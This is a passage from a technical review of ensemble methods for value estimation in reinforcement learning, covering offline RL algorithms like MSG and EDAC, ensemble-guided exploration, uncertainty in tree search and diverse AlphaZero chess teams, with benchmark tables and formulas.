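Ghasemipour and colleagues built the independent method into an algorithm called MSG. Its policy maximizes the members' mean minus four or eight standard deviations. The hardest test was antmaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach the opposite corner of a maze. In the data, the robot runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward comes at the goal, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. CQL and IQL are earlier offline methods, and the table lists the scores their inventors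 reported.

| Task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-umaze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| antmaze-large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

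The MSG scores use the best settings found for each task, which inflates them somewhat, but MSG's lead in the large mazes is too big for this alone to explain. Ensemble size also matters most in the large mazes. Using 64 members adds nothing in the smallest maze but about 26 points in antmaze-large-play.

Replacing the independent targets with shared ones changes two lines of code. After this change, agents with either 4 or 64 ensemble members failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether the shared target was a lower confidence bound or the members' minimum. Because the architecture and data stayed the same, this is unusually clean evidence that independent training targets matter.

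The results on simulated running robots are less clear. With four members, a shared lower confidence bound did worse than no ensemble, but a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 members, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed the same. However, An and colleagues obtained excellent results on these robots with a shared minimum. They needed five members or fewer on some datasets and up to 500 on others, so a fixed size of 64 may have been a bad choice for several datasets.

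Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, conclude from both sets of results that shared targets are better for the running robots, so they use shared targets there and independent ones in antmaze. They attribute the failures in the mazes to too much pessimism, which discourages the agent from trying anything new, rather than to the accidental optimism that Ghasemipour and colleagues emphasize. Both explanations are consistent with the formulas, and which one caused the failures can't be determined from the scores alone.

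Some recent methods still use shared targets. *GEM* (2026) trains every member on the same target and uses the minimum of their outputs as the cautious estimate. *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) draws a separate batch of data for each member but computes the targets from all the members together, so an error in the pooled estimate reaches every member.

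### Cheap members and narrow data

An MSG ensemble of 64 separate networks trains at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs that need less computation, each of which kept a separate target for every member. A multi-head ensemble shares all its layers except the last, which has one output per member. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several copies of the input together and returns one prediction for each. In BatchEnsemble, members share one set of weights and differ only in how they rescale it.

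With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88% of a single network's speed, MIMO at 61% and BatchEnsemble at 29%. BatchEnsemble performed best on the running robots. In antmaze, all three failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. Separate labels evidently aren't enough if the members share most of their parameters. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not investigate why these versions failed, but BatchEnsemble's members also barely disagreed when they classified unfamiliar images.

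Researchers remain interested in efficient designs because separate networks soon become impractical for large models. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a design similar to BatchEnsemble. It also notes that training members to be diverse adds computation.

Independent targets and separate networks didn't remove the need for other safeguards. MSG can add a penalty, borrowed from CQL, equal to

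α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

which lowers the values of whatever the policy wants to do and raises the values of what the data contain. In antmaze-large-play, the best 64-member ensemble did without it (α = 0). It was necessary when the data came only from experts, and useful for robots that easily fall over. An ensemble judges untried actions by generalizing from recorded ones, and a record without any bad actions gives it little reason to rate bad actions low. The members can then agree on a value that is much too high.

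### Penalizing aligned gradients

An and colleagues kept the shared target and looked for another way to make the members differ. They started with SAC-N, which extends SAC from two action-value functions to N and uses the lowest estimate in the shared target. For normally distributed outputs, the expected minimum under their formula is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 members, 1.6 with 10 and 3.0 with 500. *UNIQ* (2026) describes this growth as roughly √(2 log N). The gap grows so slowly that SAC-N would need about 19,000 members to reach the four standard deviations that MSG subtracts directly.

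SAC-N averaged 84.5 on the 18 robot datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL, but on the hopping robot it needed 200 to 500 networks. An and colleagues traced this to members that react in the same way to small changes in the action. Suppose N members agree on the value of a recorded action a, and let gⱼ be the gradient of member j's output with respect to the action. For a step of length k in direction w,

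Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k · (w · gⱼ)

so the variance between members is k² times the variance of w · gⱼ. If the gradients are nearly parallel and equally long, the members continue to agree as the action moves away from the data, and the minimum adds almost no penalty.

For gradients of length 1 with an average cosine of c between pairs, the variances in all perpendicular directions add up to

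(1 − c)(1 − 1/N)

This follows from the same arithmetic as the joint attack on image classifiers. Adding members hardly increases the total once N is large, but lowering c does. The algorithm EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) therefore adds a penalty to the members' training loss:

(Qᵢ − y)² + η/(N − 1) · (sum of the cosines between pairs of gradients)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi had used a similar penalty for image classifiers, with gradients taken with respect to pixels. EDAC needs no correct values for unrecorded actions, because it only makes the members' estimates diverge as the action moves away from the data.

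EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets, barely above SAC-N, but it needed fewer than 50 networks for the hopping robot. On a task where a robotic hand had to align a pen after training on only 5,000 recorded steps of human demonstration, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5. CQL's inventors reported 55.8 on this task, but An and colleagues could reproduce only 35.2. No method scored well on most of the other tasks with the hand.

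The penalty increases total disagreement rather than disagreement in the direction where it is smallest, which would take a lot of computation during training. The gradients of N members can differ in at most N − 1 independent directions. If an action has 24 components, an ensemble of ten members therefore has at least 15 independent directions in which every member predicts the same change in value for a small step. The method also requires actions that can change gradually, so it doesn't apply to moves in Go or chess.

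Other methods choose or train members for diversity without using action gradients. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes DNS, which saves computation by updating only some networks at a time, favoring the least correlated. MED-RL, also in the survey, uses economists' measures of inequality to make members differ. *UNIQ* gives its members different objectives by training them at different expectile levels. An expectile is a kind of average that weights errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other. These members differ even where data are plentiful, so their spread partly reflects randomness in outcomes and not only missing knowledge.

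Large ensembles may not be necessary on these benchmarks. *UNIQ* notes that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method from 2023 with only two action-value functions, can match or exceed EDAC. However, *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ReBRAC and another leading method did worse in a large maze and on a second task when limited to one function. The method it proposes is designed to use only one. A good score can therefore come from better training and does not necessarily reflect informative disagreement.

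### Disagreement where data are missing

An agent that can act can use uncertainty to guide exploration, since it learns most by trying what it knows little about. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an ensemble for this purpose on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen. Bootstrapped DQN has ten output heads on shared convolutional layers, and each head learns from its own bootstrapped targets. At the start of every game, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the game ends. If one head overrates an unexplored part of the game, the agent will eventually go there and learn that the estimate was too high.

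In the original design, each head also learns from its own random selection of the data. Each item reaches a given head with probability p, so the heads see different evidence and should differ most where evidence is scarce. On Atari, the value of p made little difference, so Osband and colleagues set it to 1 to save computation. The Atari version of bootstrapped DQN thus used no bootstrap resampling. They suggest that the separate targets kept the heads different, because small initial differences can grow when each head keeps learning from its own estimates.

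Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30% faster on average than DQN across 49 games. A majority vote of the heads often played better than any single head. The heads all agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed when the choice mattered less, so disagreement about the best action needn't mean that any head is about to make a serious mistake.

These heads shared most of their layers, as did the multi-head ensembles that failed in antmaze. Exploration requires less of an ensemble because it needs just one member to be optimistic about each unexplored option, and the agent can correct false optimism by trying the option. A lower confidence bound needs the ensemble's spread to be about as large as the actual error, and an offline agent gets no correction if the spread is too small.

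The 2018 paper identifies a case in which random starting parameters and resampling fail even for exploration. If an agent has never received a reward, every resample of its data contains only rewards of zero, so all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including places the agent has never visited.

The remedy in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is to give each member a second network with random parameters that never change. The output of member k is

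fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

where pₖ is the fixed network, called a prior function, and training adjusts only fₖ. On the training data, fₖ learns to make up the difference between the label and pₖ, so the members agree. Far from the data, fₖ has had no reason to cancel pₖ, and the members keep their random differences. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exactly the uncertainty that Bayesian statistics prescribes. Because each member learns from its own targets, disagreement about a distant state also reaches the states that lead to it.

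Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested the idea on a task in which the agent must choose correctly N times in a row, receives small penalties along the way and gets a reward only at the end. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. Ensembles of 20 without prior functions did better but could not solve the large versions, even when training pulled each member's parameters toward its own random starting values. With prior functions, the number of attempts grew roughly as N³. For N = 60, N³ is 216,000, while 2⁶⁰ is more than a billion billion.

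On a harder version of the classic problem of swinging up a pole and balancing it on a moving cart, only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive score. Prior functions also greatly improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, though the result depended on their scale. *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors With Noise* (2022) used noise instead, with results that varied by game. Compared with bootstrapped DQN, the average score rose from 2,358 to 3,414 in Alien and fell from 1,030 to 452 in Asteroids.

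Prior functions maintain disagreement only where fₖ has not learned to cancel pₖ. Doomed rings in Go are rare, but they consist of familiar local shapes, and a network may treat them much like ordinary groups. If so, what fₖ learned from ordinary groups would probably cancel most of pₖ on the rings too, and the members could still agree on the wrong evaluation. None of these experiments tested for that kind of mistake.

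### The cost to individual members

Diversity can also make the members worse. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ensembles of ten agents that took turns acting and all learned from the combined data. A typical member did worse than a single agent of the same size with the same total amount of data in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks.

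Each member of such an ensemble generates only a tenth of its training data, and the other members generate the rest. To test whether this explains why a member performs worse than a single agent, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches of data, 90% generated by the first agent and 10% by the second. The second agent did much worse, by about as much as an ensemble member trails a single agent. Members of the full ensemble still did better than this second agent, probably because they benefited from the wider range of situations that ten agents reach while exploring.

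In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members were clearly worse than that agent. Bootstrapped DQN's advantage in those games therefore came mostly from voting, although researchers had usually credited better exploration. This was easy to miss in the original evaluation, which focused on the ensemble as a whole.

The obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Smaller ensembles and shared layers made the members better but more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. A larger replay buffer helped with some robots but not consistently in the Atari games. Resampling the data made performance worse in the games tested, perhaps because each member then had less to learn from.

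Lin and colleagues had more success with Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL). Each member keeps its own policy and targets, but has extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' values. This helps the members develop features that let them learn better from one another's experience. On a simulated humanoid, with a small store of past experience, CERL cut the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. The combined policies did best in both the Atari games and the robot tasks. Lin and colleagues measured diversity by the spread of the members' votes, but did not test whether learning one another's values also makes the members more likely to share errors.

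## Ensembles of value networks inside tree search

A game program with several value networks can average their estimates before the search uses them, or keep the estimates separate and let disagreement between them influence which lines it searches and which move it plays. Researchers have built planners of both kinds, mainly to explore unfamiliar tasks or to play better with the same computing power. An ensemble that helps with either goal won't necessarily resist an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

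### From a leaf to a move

Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, describe a planner that keeps the estimates separate. It builds on AlphaZero's search but has no policy network, so K value networks have to guide it by themselves. One pass of the search works like this:

1. Starting from the current state, the planner repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches a leaf of the tree.
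2. It adds the states that can follow the leaf, and all K networks evaluate each of them. Every new state therefore starts with a list of K values.
3. It passes the leaf's own list back up the path, adding any rewards and applying the discount γ. Each state on the path keeps a separate running total for every member.

To score an action a, the planner first works out each member's estimate Qₖ(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus γ times that member's value for the next state. It then combines the K estimates in one of two ways:

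bonus: mean of Qₖ(s, a) + κ · standard deviation of Qₖ(s, a)

vote: share of members that rank a highest

AlphaZero's search favors moves with high priors and few visits. This planner's score has neither term, so it explores mostly through a bonus for disagreement among the value networks, scaled by a constant κ. A negative κ would turn the bonus into a penalty and the score into a lower confidence bound, but Miłoś and colleagues used positive values to encourage exploration. The planner makes ten passes before each action, compared with 800 in AlphaZero's training.

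### Disagreement as a guide to exploration

Miłoś and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks that give a reward only for complete success. One was Deep-sea, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used to test prior functions. The agent descends an N×N grid and reaches the reward only if it chooses correctly at every step. When N was above 20, only ensembles with a bonus (κ = 50) solved the task.

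Toy Montezuma's Revenge is a simplified maze of 24 rooms with keys, doors and traps. The ensemble had 20 members, and ten chosen at random guided each attempt.

| Setup | Runs that reached the treasure | Average number of rooms visited |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 of 43 | 4.7 |
| Ensemble without bonus | 2 of 40 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble with bonus, all members learn from all data | 22 of 50 | 13.0 |
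| Ensemble with bonus and masks | 30 of 37 | 17.5 |

Averaging alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from sending the agent where the ensemble members disagreed, and masks added more. A mask is a list of K zeros and ones that determines which members learn from a given piece of experience. A static mask stays the same while the experience is stored, much like bootstrap resampling. Dynamic masks divide each training batch among the members afresh, so a member can eventually learn from everything. Miłoś and colleagues suspect that masks stop the members from settling on the same values too early. Without masks in Deep-sea, the agent often got stuck repeating one poor path.

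The third task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. When the agent practiced on one 10×10 board at a time, it solved 73% of 250 boards with an ensemble and 50% without one. On randomly generated boards, a vote of three members solved 89.0% and a single network solved 84.7%. Using five or seven members made little difference. In another experiment, each value network had practiced on only ten boards. Single networks solved 4.9% of new boards, while pairs solved 7.1% and groups of three solved 8.5%, using a small trained network to combine their estimates.

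Deep-sea is an especially favorable test of disagreement. Its value network is a linear function with a separate input for every square, so learning about one square barely affects the others. Ensemble members start with different random values for each square and keep them until the agent visits it. Go networks generalize from familiar positions to unfamiliar ones, so the members of a Go ensemble can agree on positions that none of them was trained on.

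The training labels also limit the members' independence. Miłoś and colleagues label each state with the average of all the members' values after the search. Masks vary which states each member learns from, but members that learn from the same state get the same label, including any error in the average. The averaged label worked better than the actual outcome in all their experiments. Shared targets greatly reduced performance in some offline tasks, but an exploring agent can visit an overrated state and correct the mistake.

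### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) also built their planner for exploration. Each node stores an average value q and an uncertainty σ, and the search scores actions by q + β·σ plus the usual visit-count term. They calculate σ by averaging the standard deviations of all the estimates that have passed through the node.

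Suppose the value estimates of 100 leaves below a move each have a standard deviation of 0.2. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. Oren and colleagues keep it at 0.2, because the same network evaluates all the leaves and its errors may be correlated. This is right when every leaf contains the same misjudged ring of stones, since more visits won't reduce the error, but it overstates the uncertainty when the errors cancel.

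The planner by Miłoś and colleagues can distinguish these cases because it backs up each member separately. If one member overrates half the leaves by 0.2 and underrates the others by 0.2, its errors cancel before the planner compares it with the other members. If it overrates all the leaves by 0.2, the full error reaches the root. Neither method can recover uncertainty that is missing at the leaves.

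Oren and colleagues estimate leaf uncertainty from measures of how unfamiliar a state is, such as visit counts, and a learned estimate of how uncertain the later values are, rather than from an ensemble. Measuring unfamiliarity could in principle flag an unfamiliar position even when all value networks agree on it. In Deep-sea, their agent learned faster than an equivalent agent that didn't pass uncertainty through the search. It also found a short program in a one-instruction programming language with far fewer attempts than AlphaZero. They proposed a negative β for cautious planning but did not test it.

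### Planning when the estimates are unreliable

In *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning*, Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues (2024) asked whether uncertainty estimates can improve a search that has little time and an unreliable network. If one action has an estimated value of 20 ± 2 and another 15 ± 10, an ordinary search keeps returning to the first. Their planner searches the second more because its true value could easily be higher.

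The planner represents the value of each action by a normal distribution instead of a single number. One version draws a random value from each distribution and follows the action with the highest draw. Another follows the action with the highest upper quantile, and uses a higher quantile level as visits accumulate. The planner then gives the earlier state the distribution of the best value among its actions.

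Greshler and colleagues trained networks on 150 mazes and tested the planners on new ones, where the networks made many more mistakes. Because a computer can solve a maze exactly, they could give the planner the true size of the network's error as the uncertainty. All versions of the planner did much better than ordinary search with this information, and the quantile version still did so when they altered the uncertainties by up to 20%. They found no significant improvement when the planner used uncertainty that the network had learned to predict, or the disagreement of an ensemble.

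The perfect uncertainty gave the planner a lot of information. If the planner knows that an estimate of 20 is wrong by exactly 5, the true value must be 15 or 25. The perfect uncertainty also included any error that all ensemble members would share, which disagreement does not capture. Greshler and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap this explains, and they tested only mazes and one other simple game. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that an ensemble's spread is accurate enough to improve a search.

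They also found that a planner should treat uncertainty differently when searching than when acting. Taking the best of several uncertain values inflates the result. For example, two actions with independent, normally distributed values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have an expected maximum of 0.56. Choosing a move by these inflated values often worked badly. With perfect uncertainty estimates, the planner did best when it searched optimistically, then chose a move whose value was high even at a low quantile.

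### Two networks for the price of one

In *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) combined a large network with a small one that needs an eighth as much computation, aiming for stronger play from a fixed amount of computing power. The small network guides a wide search, and the large one evaluates the positions that this search has visited most. Where both have evaluated a position, the program takes the plain average of their values and uses the large network's move priors.

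The test game was NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, played on a 9×9 board. The pair reached a rating of 527 with a budget equal to 1,600 evaluations by the large network, split evenly between the two networks. An established NoGo program scored 0 on the same scale. The best ratings for the large and small networks alone were 472 and 323.

This planner doesn't use disagreement between its two networks, and averaging may not explain much of its strength. Replacing the small network with an even weaker one gave comparable results, so Lan, Li and colleagues suggested that the small network's extra look-ahead matters more than its quality. Two networks combined this way can play better than either one alone even if they share their worst mistakes.

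### A disputed trap and an agreed trap

A small example shows what each rule can catch. Three networks evaluate a sound move at 0.60. Two other moves are traps that lose the game, and the networks disagree about one but agree about the other.

| Move | Members' values | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound move | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
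| Disputed trap | 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Agreed trap | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Given a choice between the sound move and the disputed trap, a program that uses the mean chooses the trap. The trap's standard deviation is 0.23, and subtracting it once lowers the score to 0.42, so the cautious rule chooses the sound move. Any multiplier on the standard deviation above 0.22 would be enough. A vote is tied, since one member prefers the trap, one prefers the sound move and one rates them equally.

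The bonus ranks the disputed trap well above the sound move. This helps the search by attracting visits that may reveal the loss, but it would be a bad rule for choosing the final move. This fits the finding by Greshler and colleagues that a planner should be optimistic while searching and cautious when it acts.

The trap that the members agree on passes every test. Their standard deviation is only 0.008, so the program would have to subtract about 43 standard deviations before the sound move scored higher. With a multiplier that large, the program would also reject many good moves because of trivial disagreements between members.

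In a two-player game, the program must also apply the penalty from its own perspective, even when scoring the opponent's moves. Suppose the members value the position after an opponent's reply at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 for the program. For the opponent, the values are −0.95, −0.60 and −0.40, with a mean of −0.65 and a lower bound of −0.88. If the search scores the opponent's moves by that lower bound, it will neglect this reply, which may be the refutation. A cautious program should instead assume that uncertain positions favor the opponent.

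The experiments with Deep-sea, mazes and Sokoban don't test this because those tasks have no opponent. NoGo has an opponent, but the program that plays it doesn't use the spread between its two networks.

### Why search finds shared overestimates

The maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is correct on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the optimizer's curse. A program that chooses the highest-valued line from thousands therefore tends to choose one whose value is overestimated. Averaging the estimates of several networks changes which errors are likely to influence that choice.

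Suppose a search compares leaves that all have the same true value. As before, each member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The average error of K members has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/K), of which r·s² comes from the shared part. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared part makes up, on average, this fraction of the winning leaf's overestimate:

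r / (r + (1 − r)/K)

With r = 0.6, the shared fraction of the error variance is 60% for a single network, 82% for an average of three and 94% for an average of ten. Averaging removes most of the errors specific to one member, so the errors that still mislead the search are mostly shared.

The highest error among 10,000 independent leaves is expected to be about 3.9s with one network and 3.1s with an average of ten. The typical standard deviation between the members is only 0.63s, and under these assumptions it is no larger at the winning leaf than elsewhere. A lower confidence bound therefore subtracts roughly the same amount from every leaf and barely changes their order. When it does change the order, it favors leaves on which the members agree, whether or not the members are right.

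Unlike this calculation, AlphaZero's search averages values instead of passing up the maximum. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes that averaging tends to underestimate the value of the best line, while taking the maximum overestimates it. Some selection remains even with averaging, because the search visits moves that look good more often and the program finally has to choose one. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the related problem of search pathology, in which deeper minimax search magnifies evaluation errors, but adds that it is uncommon in practice.

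The search can also correct an isolated overestimate by looking further ahead. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game, averaging over several positions in a line greatly reduced value errors in Go, probably because some estimates were too high and others too low. Some overestimates, such as that of a doomed ring in Go, persist even when an ensemble is used in the search, because they recur throughout the subtree, whatever the opponent replies, and in most of the ensemble's members.

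Experiments with language models show that selection can make a learned evaluator fail even without an adversary. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used a value model to choose which partial solutions to continue, and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the search solved 7.0 percentage points more problems than plain sampling when each method produced one solution, but 23.9 points fewer when each produced 32. The deficit grew to 32.8 points when training had left out the hardest problems. In most failures, the value model had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer.

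A follow-up by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, added an ensemble of ten components to the last layer of a value model. The search chose partial solutions at random, weighted by how likely each was to be the best. On easier school mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem, this raised the share solved from 85.8% to 90.5%, about the same as the 90.8% for plain sampling. With one solution per problem, it solved 67.8%, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary value model. Some of the gain with 16 solutions may come from choosing more varied solutions, since only one of the 16 has to be right. The ten components shared the rest of the network and all the training labels, so they had little protection against shared errors.

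### One pool of self-play games or several

The members' independence depends largely on where their training games come from. Generating one pool of self-play games and training every member on it takes the least compute, but the members then learn from the same positions and results. If the winner of a game blundered earlier and the opponent missed it, every member learns to associate the bad position with a win. Different seeds can change how each network generalizes from that label, but all the networks still train on it.

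Masks can divide the pool so that members learn from different games. But the same players generated all the games, so any kind of position they never reach is missing from every member's data. Each member also gets less data. If the program uses the ensemble's average to choose moves in self-play, a shared mistake can persist because both sides misjudge the position in the same way and neither learns to exploit it.

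Separate self-play runs give each member its own games and results. The members then share only the method, meaning the rules, the way of generating games, the search and perhaps the network design. This should remove errors that come from an unlucky result or an accident of one run's playing style. In a comparison of reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that members differed more when the seed varied from the start of pretraining than when it varied only in fine-tuning.

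Separate runs don't help if the method itself makes some positions rare. Suppose a certain kind of ring appears in one self-play game in 10,000. Two runs of a million games will each contain about 100 such games. Even if none of these games are the same, both networks will have trained on too few examples. This may be why separately built Go programs all misjudge rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* also considers shared properties a more likely cause than a separate flaw in each program.

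The NoGo experiments included both arrangements. In one, the two networks each trained on their own two million games, and the pair played better than either network alone at every stage of training. In the other, the networks generated games together and both learned from the shared pool. The large network trained this way was up to 252 rating points stronger than the best large network trained alone on the same budget, even when it played without its partner. Lan, Li and colleagues did not measure whether sharing games also made the two networks' errors more alike, and no published experiment seems to compare the error correlation of value networks trained on a shared pool with that of networks trained on separate pools.

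Ten separate runs need ten times as many self-play games as one run of the same length. If the total number of games is fixed, each run gets a tenth of them and probably produces a weaker network. Separate runs are therefore worthwhile only if the errors they remove are the ones that matter in play or under attack.

### Tests against adversarial policies

Nobody appears to have published a test of an ensemble of value networks inside tree search against an adversarial policy, in Go or any other game. None of the defenses Tseng and colleagues tested in Go was an ensemble. The small ensemble that averages a network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves was tested on altered boards, not against an opponent that had to reach those positions through play.

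*SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies adversarial policies in multi-agent games where agents see only part of the situation, notes that earlier research mostly assumes a victim that always uses the same trained policy. The nearest evidence on ensembles therefore comes from image classifiers, where ensembles withstand transferred attacks better than attacks aimed at every member. But classifiers don't look ahead, so those results can't show whether combining search with disagreement among ensemble members would do better.

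A convincing test in Go would train a new adversary against the complete program, including its rule for handling disagreement between members. The attack used by Tseng and colleagues simulates the victim's moves by querying its network. Against an ensemble of K members, each simulated move would take K queries, so the attack would need more compute even if every member shared the same weakness. The experimenters would have to record each member's evaluation of the lost positions to tell whether the ensemble evaluates positions more accurately or only makes the attack require more compute.

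The ensemble should also be compared with a single network given the same amount of computation. Sixteen networks searching 4,096 visits per move need about as much as one network of the same size searching 65,536. Tseng and colleagues retrained a network, v9, through nine rounds of attack. Raising its search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits reduced the last adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%. An ensemble of sixteen such networks would have to bring that rate below 42% to be the better use of the same hardware.

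## A team of diverse AlphaZero chess players

A program's training games largely determine which positions its value network misjudges, so ensemble members that play different games might make different mistakes. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) extended AlphaZero to a team of up to ten chess players, rewarded the players for putting their pieces in different places, and tested the team on puzzles that confuse a single AlphaZero. They measured puzzle scores and match results but not the correlation between the players' value errors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ensembles of value networks.

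### Why the puzzles defeat AlphaZero

The researchers first used two small collections to study what makes the puzzles hard. The Penrose set has 53 positions and is named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In the best-known one, Black has far stronger pieces, but they are placed so awkwardly that White can draw by moving the king from one white square to another. Others are fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defense that the stronger side can't break. A program solves a Penrose puzzle if its estimate after searching is within 0.25 of the true value, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The Challenge set contains longer puzzles, in which the program has to find the right move at every step.

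Zahavy and colleagues then started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. The last three rows of the table add further changes one after another.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also start from later steps of the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
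| Also choose early moves more randomly | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also vary the counter for the 50-move draw rule | 94.11% | 100% |

(The first two Challenge scores correspond to 2 and 13 out of 17, although the paper describes 15 puzzles.)

After ordinary training, the value network rated the original Penrose position as a win for White, and search changed this to a loss. After training on the puzzles, both the network and the search correctly gave a draw. The network's design was the same in both cases, so it was evidently able to represent the right evaluation but had lacked games from such positions. In Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* (2023), Zahavy says that if you control the games a program sees, "you basically control how it will generalize".

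Two further tests show that the repair was narrow. In both, AlphaZero trained on 36 Penrose puzzles and was tested on the other 17. When the researchers split the set at random, it solved 15 of the 17 test puzzles (88.24%). When they held out the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved 2 of 17 (11.76%). The training puzzles in the second test included another Penrose position built on a similar idea, but this hardly helped. KataGo had the same difficulty with new kinds of ring. More data can remove a known blind spot but does much less for undiscovered ones.

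The 3.64% is puzzling because the paper elsewhere reports 40.88% for AlphaZero on the Penrose set, with what appears to be the same training setup and search budget. A stricter scoring threshold might explain the difference, since the researchers also used a threshold of 0.1. The improvement to 96.23% may therefore be smaller than it looks. It also took a great deal of practice, with half of all games starting from about 70 positions.

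Someone also had to supply those positions. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) automate this step by restarting self-play from positions the program has misjudged. They score each position by the average of (search value − final result)² from that point to the end of the game. When they continued training a strong 9×9 Go network this way, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement.

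This method should help with fortresses, because a game the program evaluates as winning ends in a draw and the position gets a high score. It is less promising for rings, because if both sides evaluate a doomed ring as safe and neither captures it, the game ends as the network predicted and the score stays low.

### One network, several players

All the players on the team share one network. A label in the input tells the network which player it should act as, and everything else about the trunk is common to the team. The network outputs move priors and a value, as in AlphaZero, plus a second value that predicts future diversity reward. Player 0 learns only from game results. The others receive

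λ · game result + (1 − λ) · diversity reward

with the same λ for all of them.

The diversity reward depends on where a player's pieces usually stand. Let ψᵢ be a long list that records how often each piece occupies each square in player i's games, together with castling rights. Let j be the player whose list is closest to player i's, and let d be the distance between the two lists. In a position whose pieces and castling rights are described by φ, player i receives

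(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where ℓ is the distance the designers want. Suppose that player i's king stands on g1 more often than player j's. As long as d is below ℓ, the first factor is positive, so player i earns extra reward for having its king on g1 and the two players drift apart. At d = ℓ the reward vanishes and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond ℓ the factor turns negative and pulls the player back. It is 0.875 at half the intended distance and −2.375 at one and a half times that distance, so the pull grows steeply. Without it, Zahavy and colleagues note, players often end up either strong or diverse but not both.

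The idea comes from *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which used distances between average features to find ten different gaits for simulated walking robots. DOMiNO protects quality differently, giving diversity more weight only while a policy earns at least a set fraction of the first policy's reward, as *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains.

For an ensemble of value networks, this kind of diversity has two drawbacks. First, ψᵢ is an average over whole games, so a type of position that appears in one game in 10,000 barely changes it, and the objective gives a player almost no reward for reaching that position. A player can satisfy the objective by castling early or developing a bishop differently, and will reach a fortress or another rare structure only as a side effect.

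The players also have different objectives. During search, each player adds its diversity reward to its estimate of who is winning, so two players can score a move differently even when they agree about the likely result. When the researchers left the diversity reward out of the search, the team gained less from having several players, so some of the useful variety came from these different objectives. To treat disagreement as a warning, a program would have to compare only the ordinary value outputs.

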